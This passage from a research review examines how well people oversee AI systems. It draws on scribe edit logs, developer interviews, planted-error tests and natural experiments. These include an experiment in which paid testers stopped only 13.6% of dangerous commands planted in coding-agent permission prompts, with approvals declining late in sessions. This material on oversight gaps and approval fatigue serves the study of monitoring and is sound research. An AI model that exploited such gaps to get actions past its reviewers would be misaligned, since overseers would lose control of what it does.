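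To calculate a catch rate, researchers would also need to know how many drafts contained errors, which depends on what they count as an error. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found a confirmed fault in 28% to 97% of them, depending on the standard. If clinicians left 14.9% of notes unedited, as in the earlier study, all the unedited notes could be sound at the 28% fault rate, but at the 97% rate at least 11.9% of all notes would be both faulty and unedited.

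### Checks that leave no record

If a clinician reads a draft carefully, finds nothing wrong and signs it, the log looks the same as if the clinician had signed it unread. In a survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, healthcare professionals said they checked an average of 70% of AI-generated documents line by line, and checked less when they trusted the tool more. The true share may be lower, because people tend to overestimate how well they work with AI, but an edit log can't show whether it is.

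Logs can also miss the time clinicians spend reading drafts they reject. The New York researchers could not tell whether clinicians had read the drafts they did not use. In comments quoted by TechTarget, they estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that replies took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. The 24-second saving on replies that used a draft could disappear if clinicians also read the four in five drafts they rejected.

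Logs can miss checks that people make outside the product. When other companies build agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees the agent's individual actions but often not what happens to them later. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. The true figures could be lower, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. They could also be higher, because a company's employees may review the agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot observe.

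A programmer might approve every command that Claude Code requests, then read all the changed code, run the tests and ask a colleague to review the pull request. The permission log would show a 100% approval rate even if the two of them caught every defect before the code went into use. Linking the log to records of tests, code reviews and later repairs would show more of this work, but not what anyone looked at while reading the code. The linked records would not help with a command that deletes a database, because the damage would happen before the code review.

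## Observing and interviewing people who oversee AI

Researchers who watch or interview people overseeing AI can learn what those people read, what they skip and why. Researchers can also find kinds of oversight that a count of approvals leaves out, such as deciding in advance what an AI may do.

### What developers do besides reviewing output

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, and published the results in June 2026. Sixteen of them used software agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. When asked what overseeing an agent meant to them, the developers described four kinds of work.

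- **Control in advance.** Developers set limits before they give the agent a task. One keeps a list of things the agent may never delete. Another constantly updates a file of instructions that explains the project to the agent.
- **Joint planning.** Developers draft a plan with the agent and split the job into small parts that they can test separately. If the agent keeps missing the point, one of them writes the crucial lines of code by hand.
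- **Monitoring.** Developers can watch the agent work and interrupt it, but these developers rarely did.
- **Review afterwards.** Developers read and test the result. They talked about this more than anything else.

Like standing permissions, limits set in advance can distort an approval rate. A developer who has blocked deletions is never asked to approve one, so the log may show fewer refusals for that developer than for someone who did less to prevent harm.

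The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, so this division partly reflects their questions. The lack of monitoring may also be outdated. On production software, these developers mostly gave agents small tasks that took about a minute or less, which left little to watch. Developers can now leave agents running for hours, as Anthropic noted in August 2026.

Several developers felt they had little control over how an agent operated, and one used an agent that another team had set up. When planning, they found it hard to judge how much detail the agent needed. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may build in exactly that stop, while an experienced programmer would see that the length of the stop should be adjustable. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the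 prompt and start again.

The code was hard to review because the developers had not written it. One spent quite a while on a font size change. They also had to review the code again after each fix, since the agent might have altered other parts of it.

### Rules of thumb for deciding what to check

Agents produce more code than most developers can read closely. The interviews revealed four rules of thumb that developers use to save time, and each can let errors through.

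| Rule of thumb | How an error can get through |
|---|---|
| A good plan means good work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | The tests do not cover the fault |
| A quick look will reveal problems | The fault is in a detail |
| It is reasonable to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | The developer cannot recognise the fault |

The rule about tests would have missed every silent defect in the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, because those defects were designed to pass the automatic checks. One interviewed developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement. But people would then have to oversee the tests and notice any requirements they left out.

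One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and they "looked legit". A log could record this as a complete review, though he admitted he was not able to judge Go code.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. This check is less useful when the agents make the same mistakes. If each agent is wrong on 10% of tasks and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of tasks. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every wrong answer, so comparing their answers catches none of the errors.

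Dhanorkar and colleagues see these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but interviews cannot measure how many errors each rule lets through.

### Watching experienced developers at work

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. The title refers to "vibe coding", trusting an AI to write software without carefully reviewing the code. The 13 observed developers had a median of nine years' professional experience. Each spent 45 minutes on a task of their choice, thinking aloud while the researchers asked questions, and then gave a half-hour interview.

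Eleven of the 13 developers made a plan or revised one the agent had drafted, and the other two were only fixing bugs. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt.

Nine developers, all working in their own area of expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. They followed the agent's decisions and tried out the program, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing system worked.

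Huang and colleagues conclude that experienced developers validate all of an agent's output. This is true only if trying out a program counts as validation, and trying it out would miss a fault that does not show on the screen. The developers who knew least about the task read the least code, which matches the fourth rule of thumb, but three people are too few to establish a pattern.

In the survey, developers reported changing the code the agent produced about half the time. Twenty-three respondents thought agents were unsuitable for producing code without changes or checks, while five thought they were suitable. No respondent said that agents could replace human decision-making.

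These developers describe close control, while in Anthropic's logs, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Both can be accurate, because developers can control the agent through plans, limits and code review instead of refusing individual commands. Someone who has agreed on a plan and handed over two steps of it will mostly see commands they expected. The logs also cover a far wider group of users than the survey does.

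### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

A single session cannot show how oversight changes as the novelty wears off. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students used an AI assistant to work through exercises. On top of teaching and grading, the tutors had to read anonymised records of at least five student conversations with the assistant each week and write feedback on how it should have behaved.

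One researcher observed the tutors' 12 weekly meetings without taking part. The team also held two workshops, after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

At first, the tutors saw some point in improving the assistant, though they were unsure what they were aiming for. By the first workshop they were calling the work "tiring" and "boring", and they brought it up less and less in their meetings. Only one tutor rated their own mastery of the task higher in week 9 than in week 5, and some rated it lower.

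The tutors' biggest concern was that they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to establish the feedback's quality before exposing students to any changes. The assistant's instructions changed only once, in week 9. The tutors therefore had very little causal power, which is one of the conditions for effective oversight. A count of completed reviews might not have revealed this problem, since it could have stayed constant throughout.

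### What a better interface could and could not improve

In week 9, Faas and colleagues added five features to the tutors' interface. They also used the feedback collected so far to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to get shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

| Change | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Seven of the eight valued it, and it made the work less monotonous |
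| Sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Inbox with comments on their feedback | They found it useful but wanted comments more often |
| Saving conversations for later | One used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Messages to students | These allowed more direct corrections, but students could not reply |
| Revised instructions for the assistant | They wanted their feedback to have an effect continuously, not once |

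The sharing feature met an existing need. Before it was added, the tutors passed anonymised conversations to each other through private channels, which the interface's log would not record.

After the changes, ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But only one tutor rated the work as more sociable than before, even though the tutors praised the sharing feature in the workshop. Faas and colleagues suggest the feature made the tutors more aware of what the task lacked. The evidence about particular features is weak because the tutors got all six changes at once, used them for only about three weeks and had no comparison group. Their own coursework was probably also getting heavier towards the end of term.

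The interface could not give tutors a standard for judging the assistant. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Software can show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team has to decide how much help the assistant should give.

Nobody can calculate a catch rate without that decision either. Suppose one tutor rejects a hint because it gives away too much, and another thinks the hint was right. The rejection is a catch by the first tutor's standard and a false alarm by the second's.

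### Willing participants who know they are being watched

People who agree to such studies may differ from other overseers. The researchers in the interview study worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed, partly because confidentiality agreements made people at other companies reluctant to take part. Huang and colleagues sent their survey to 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and analysed 99 responses. Developers who had given up on agents, or who used them carelessly, may have been less likely to answer.

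Small samples are better at showing that a practice exists than how common it is. If one developer in ten follows a rule of thumb, 17 randomly chosen interviewees have an 83% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9¹⁷). But if nine of 13 developers review every change, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all developers who do so is about 42% to 87%, even if the 13 are a random sample.

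People may also work differently when someone is watching, which researchers call an observer effect. The developers Huang and colleagues watched may have read more code than usual, because it is awkward to skip a page while explaining your work to a researcher. They also chose which task to show. Researchers could test for an observer effect by comparing each person's editor logs from the observed session with logs from ordinary weeks. If people spend twice as long on each change when watched, they look more careful in the session than they usually are.

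A longer study may reduce the problem, since it is hard to keep up a performance for three months. The tutors told researchers that the work bored them. People have little reason to invent an admission like that, or a developer's remark that he does not go through an agent's work line by line, so such statements are more credible than claims of diligence.

### Claims of careful checking

One developer told Huang and colleagues that an agent had helped him finish a job in three days that would have taken two weeks. He didn't think anyone had caught a bug since. The code may have been sound, or people may have missed its bugs. None of the three studies recorded which outputs were wrong, so their reports of careful checking cannot be used to calculate what share of errors people caught.

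Overseers cannot report lapses they did not notice. Before their laboratory study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, which in one case was a citation of an article that did not exist. People also misjudge things that are easier to notice, such as how fast they work with AI.

In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of editor logs from 800 developers, half of whom used AI, and surveyed 62 other developers who had used it. In the logs, AI users wrote more code, but also deleted more and switched more often between the editor and other programs. The survey respondents reported higher productivity but little other change. This contrast suggests that people overlook changes in how they work, but does not prove it, because the logs and the survey came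 from different people.

Self-reports can still be useful if researchers compare a person's answers with each other. In the laboratory study, 16 programmers each fixed one silent defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. Differences between people were less informative, since those who generally gave themselves high ratings did not reliably spend longer or run more tests. An interviewer may therefore learn more by asking which of last week's reviews was the most careful than by asking how careful someone usually is.

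## Planting known errors to measure how many are caught

An examiner can measure a person's catch rate directly by planting known errors in their work and recording how many they stop. Interviews and activity logs cannot give this rate when nobody knows which outputs were wrong.

Planting errors saves a lot of checking when real errors are rare. If 1% of an AI's outputs are wrong, reviewers have to check about 20,000 outputs to find 200 errors, while an examiner can plant 200. The estimate is also more precise. In the earlier example of a permission-prompt audit, reviewers checked 1,270 actions and estimated a catch rate of 60%, with an interval from 43% to 78%. If users stopped 120 of 200 planted errors, the estimate would also be 60%, but the interval would run from 53% to 67%. But this figure describes the planted errors, and people may catch real ones more or less often.

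### False weapons at airport checkpoints

Airports have planted errors in live work for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that US checkpoints would soon get threat image projection, a system that shows security screeners fictional images of items such as guns. Screeners look for weapons in X-ray images and do not check an AI's output, but they face a similar problem because almost everything they see is harmless and a miss can be disastrous.

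Threat image projection overlays a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the projected image; otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

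Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate, the share of projected items they detect, falls below a minimum must have extra training. At many airports, they must also pass a test before they return to screening. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rates.

### How many planted items a fair score needs

A screener's hit rate depends partly on luck, because some projected items are much harder to see than others. Buser and colleagues studied how much luck matters, using about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. If a score has reliability *r*, a score based on *k* times as many projections has reliability

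*k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*].

In the first six months, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. Doubling the number to 186 would give 0.82. For decisions about individuals, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 projections per screener.

By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 projections per screener, more than any screener saw. Average hit rates had risen over the four years, so the screeners' scores had become too similar to separate good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved, or may have learned to recognise the stored images. An employer who plants ten errors a year in each person's work can therefore learn something about the staff as a whole, but should not discipline individuals over the results.

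### Whether projected threats resemble real ones

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projections from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, compared with 8% of projections onto a bag.

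Unrealistic images are probably easier to detect, which would inflate the hit rate, 88% at this airport. For example, if screeners detected 98% of the unrealistic images and 83% of the realistic ones, the overall rate would be 88%, five points higher than the rate for realistic images.

Airports can check this by sending people through security with real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates on projections with the results of nearly 1,200 such covert tests. Screeners found the real item in 79% of the tests, a lower rate than for projections. But screeners who did better on projections also did better in the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Projections are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but a screener who finds 90% of projections would not necessarily find 90%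 of real weapons.

The system in that study also did not record false alarms. It counted the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as those on liquids. Some airports avoid this problem for checked baggage by inserting complete images of bags, some with weapons and some without. This works only where screeners cannot see the actual bag.

### Why people miss rare targets

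People who seldom see a target become less willing to say that an ambiguous image shows one, and they stop searching sooner, which may be why they missed a larger share of rare targets in the earlier labelling experiments. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this with radiologists who read mammograms at a US hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal work. These were real images from past patients, so they didn't look artificial the way some airport projections do. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

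| | Normal work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on normal cases | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their group had missed in normal work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The cancers were therefore visible to experts who expected to see many cancers. But the laboratory differed from normal work in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. The researchers argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation because radiologists should care more about patients they believe are real.

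The mammogram study is one of the few direct comparisons of laboratory and workplace catch rates for the same errors and the same kind of professional. The catch rate was 88% in the laboratory and 70% in the workplace. The study included only 50 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for the workplace rate is wide, from about 56% to 81%.

Long stretches of searching can also lower hit rates. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport projections in which hit rates began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

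### Anthropic's dangerous command

Anthropic used planted errors in 2026 to test how well people review the permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what they were being evaluated on.

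They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%, 95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The automatic check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped the command, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
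| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the check allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

The testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it, instead of six. A more careful reviewer who stopped 60% of the check's misses would raise the joint catch rate to about 96%.

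Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after approving dozens of harmless ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor chose the timing at random, the late group may include more people who had clicked through their prompts quickly from the start.

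Because each tester got only one planted error, the experiment also cannot show how the 13.6% is spread among testers. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or perhaps everyone reads some. In the first case, a company could assign the reviewing to the careful testers. To find out, researchers would need to test each person many times, as airports do.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

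The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They had little to lose if a command deleted something, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. In that case, developers would stop such commands more often at work than the testers did in the experiment. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made the testers more careful, or led them to concentrate on the coding and treat the prompts as a distraction.

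Some evidence suggests that developers are careless about approvals in their real work too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but more credible ones because the respondents were admitting carelessness.

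The 13.6% alone does not show how well the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, because Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts in normal use. If the testers approved safe commands at about the same rate, they had some ability to spot dangerous ones, though not much. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the automatic check blocked in this experiment.

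Anthropic also had an interest in the result, as it did in its comparison of flagged sessions. A study's organisers can influence its outcome by choosing which commands count as clearly dangerous, because an automatic check does best on the kinds of command its developers had in mind. These problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap between 13.6% and 89.0%, because it is so large. The experiment is good evidence that paid testers seldom stop an obviously dangerous command, but weaker evidence about developers protecting their own work.

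In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

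This catch rate is more than four times as high as Anthropic's, but the two are hard to compare. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were planted errors and a session took a few minutes. Refusal rates also varied widely by action, with 12% of participants refusing to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight and 79% refusing to let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some participants may have been happy for the assistant to make the call, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

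### Planted errors in medical work

Researchers have planted errors in the advice AI gives doctors, though mostly in experiments rather than live care. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct in order to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

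When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the radiologists' ratings were correct. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Their catch rates may have been somewhat higher, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong rating.

Radiologists did far better when their task was to look for errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and colleagues that used 200 radiology reports seeded with mistakes such as confusing left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending and resident radiologists caught 80.0%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but oversight at work often resembles using advice to reach a diagnosis more than proofreading a report.

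If people can choose whether to consult the AI, some will never see the planted error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores. Researchers calculating a catch rate from such a trial would have to exclude errors the physicians never saw, since they could not have caught them.

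### Choosing which errors to plant

Planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, including in how convincing they are. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with help from an AI whose mistakes were its own rather than planted. They resisted its wrong advice 92% of the time when they judged that none of its cited sources supported the answer, but only 35% when they thought a source did. An examiner who plants wrong answers without plausible sources could therefore greatly overestimate how well physicians resist bad advice.

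Missing information is particularly hard to plant. To create an omission in a clinical note, a researcher has to remove a fact everywhere it appears or can be inferred. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automatic checks on clinical notes, 44% of attempts to completely remove a fact failed a later check. If researchers had used those notes anyway, they would have counted some readers as missing an error that was not there.

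Omissions can also be harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but an average catch rate will still depend on the mix of errors planted.

Suppose people catch 80% of invented facts and 30% of omissions. If an examiner plants equal numbers of both, the measured catch rate is 55%. But if omissions make up 80% of the AI's real errors, the true rate is 40% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%). Researchers can correct for this by reporting the catch rate for each type separately and weighting it by that type's share of real errors, but they first need to audit real outputs to find that share.

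### Planting errors in live work

A planted error must be harmless if someone misses it. Airport systems remove the projected weapon, and Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt. Evans and colleagues gave their 100 mammograms fictitious names and numbers and kept the radiologists' readings out of official records. For an AI-drafted message to a patient, the software would have to block the message even if a clinician approved it. It would also have to tell the clinician quickly that the error was planted, before they phoned the patient or changed a prescription because of it.

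People can consent to planted errors without knowing when they will appear. All 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case as out of place. Airport screeners also know that the system is testing them. Telling people that they will be tested may make them somewhat more careful, but testing them secretly could damage trust, especially if managers use the results to punish them.

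The examiner also needs enough planted errors. For a 95% confidence interval that extends *m* on either side of a catch rate *p*, the number needed is about

3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*².

If the catch rate is around 50%, an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires about 96 planted errors, and plus or minus 5 points requires about 384. Suppose a clinician reviews 50 AI drafts a day and the examiner plants an error in 1% of them. That clinician would need 192 working days to review 96 planted errors. A team of 20 would need about ten days, but the result would describe only the team's average. The examiner should also include drafts known to be correct, as Evans and colleagues did with normal mammograms, to measure false alarms.

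Planting errors at a higher rate would give an answer sooner, but it would also make errors more common, which could make people more vigilant. Planting errors in another 1% of drafts hardly changes what clinicians see if 5% already contain one, but it makes errors about 11 times as common if only 0.1% do. Airports accept such an increase because they want screeners to stay alert, and they can keep the projections running permanently. A hospital that planted errors for a month and then stopped could not assume that its clinicians would keep catching the same share of errors. It could estimate how much planting affects the catch rate by randomly assigning some clinicians to see more planted errors than others and comparing the two groups.

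## Natural experiments from faults, rule changes and case assignment

Faults, rule changes and court schedules can reveal how people oversee an algorithm when the stakes are real. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong risk scores for live reports of child abuse. Nobody could ethically do this on purpose, because a child might come to harm if staff believed the scores. But researchers did not randomly assign the groups compared in such studies, so each study needs another reason to believe that the groups are alike.

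### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A call worker at the county's hotline decides whether the agency investigates a report. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses public records on the family to predict whether a child will enter foster care or be reported again. It shows the worker a single score from 1 to 20. If any child's foster-care score is 18 or higher, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", though the worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

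De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool missed information in a family's record. The researchers later recalculated each score with corrected inputs and compared it with the score the worker had seen. The two scores were usually the same or close, but sometimes they were far apart.

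They analysed 11,802 reports on which workers were free to decide, leaving out, for example, allegations that the law required the county to investigate.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Before the tool, would have had the "mandatory" label | 58% |
| With the tool, should have had the label | 71% |
| With the tool, had the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| With the tool, had the label wrongly | 57% |

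Workers therefore went along with 57% of the wrong labels, but they would have investigated many of those families without the label. They investigated about 45% of reports overall, and families with a wrong label probably had above-average risk.

Workers also seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among reports displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Among reports that should have had the "mandatory" label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

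The workers had heard the allegation and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's true history. They had also learned to do the job without a score. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

### Did workers correct the errors or ignore the score?

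De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers used the score but were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. A simpler explanation is that the score never had much influence, since a worker who never looked at the score would also investigate high-risk families at the same rate whatever the tool showed.

The table compares these explanations for families who should have been labeled "mandatory". The tool's figures in the first three rows are hypothetical.

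| How workers treat the score | Before the tool | Score correct | Score far too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| They always follow it | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| They use it, but fall back on their own judgment when it is wrong | 58% | 71% | 58% |
| What the study found | 58% | About 71% | About 71% |

None of the three explanations fits. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that the tool changed decisions, but if the rise was just as large when the tool showed a low score, the score itself cannot have caused it. Perhaps the tool's arrival led workers to study families' records more closely, as the score may have led social workers to do in the Colorado trial. Something else may also have changed in August 2016, although the researchers knew of no new policy. The last figure is also imprecise because scores that were far too low were uncommon.

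When the score shown was too high, however, workers investigated families about as often as they investigated families for whom the same score was correct, except in the highest band. If workers had ignored the score, they probably would have investigated the overestimated families less often. This suggests that the score had some influence on their decisions and that they often failed to correct overestimates.

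The study is therefore good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but weak evidence that they could tell when it was wrong. In a related study of college advisers, *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) show that observational data alone cannot prove that experts used outside information to choose the right action for each person.

Without randomization, this comparison relies on the affected families being otherwise similar to those with correct scores. That is doubtful, because a query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is zero. The fault therefore affected only families with something on their record, and a worker who opens the record is well placed to notice that kind of error. Workers might do worse with errors they can't see in the records.

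The corrected scores are also imperfect, because some inputs, such as which adult the agency considers the perpetrator, can change as a case develops. If an investigation led to such a change, the corrected score would partly reflect the decision that the researchers were using it to judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this effect to be small. Among investigated families with a shown score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose shown score was too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the corrected scores, but only for families whom workers chose to investigate.

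### How case assignment reveals the quality of overrides

At the hotline, the algorithm's errors were accidental. Researchers can use court data to evaluate overrides when the algorithm is working as intended, because many courts assign cases to judges almost at random.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The court sits around the clock and its judges rotate, so the judge a defendant gets depends largely on the time of arrest. Judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and overrode it in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

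A lenient judge will release more people who go on to miss court or commit a crime, even if that judge predicts behaviour well. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how the 80% with the algorithm's lowest risk scores would have behaved.

Court records could not show whether jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released (the selective labels problem), so the researchers estimated this from the differences between judges. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, 12% of those released by judges with an 80% release rate commit misconduct, and 13% of those released by judges with a 90% release rate do. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group, including the people in jail. This works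 only if all the judges get similar defendants, which near-random assignment provides.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking people to release at random, though the 95% confidence interval is roughly 41% to 97%.

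The comparison with random choice is the most striking result and the least certain. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. That would mean the jailed defendants were less likely to commit misconduct than the released ones. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, enough to reverse the comparison.

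These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the algorithm would have done worse than the judge, mainly by being too strict. Angelova and colleagues set their algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so it could not be stricter overall than the judge. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend detention too often. In that case, the best override policy might be to keep its ranking and change the threshold for recommending detention.

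### What distinguishes the judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance variation.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. They also did not differ detectably in experience, gender, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, the only clear difference among the eight characteristics tested. Even if none of the eight mattered, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in three (1 − 0.95⁸, treating the tests as independent).

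Both groups used the facts behind the risk score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have.

- The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well.
- They were more lenient than the better judges towards people with aggravating factors noted in the file, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.
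- They set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. The better judges more often required supervision or drug treatment.
- After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released about 6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. The better judges did not noticeably react.

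A court could act on some of this, for example by telling judges which details in the file predict misconduct, but the evidence is only suggestive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the sample of judges is small, and the researchers could not reliably identify which judges were better.

Near-random assignment would fail if, for instance, clerks saved difficult cases for trusted judges. Angelova and colleagues found no sign of this in the recorded characteristics of defendants. Their method also relies on the line through the judges' results continuing as expected up to a release rate of 100%. With a more flexible line, the estimated misconduct rate if everyone were released was 13.5% instead of 14.7%, and the main conclusion held.

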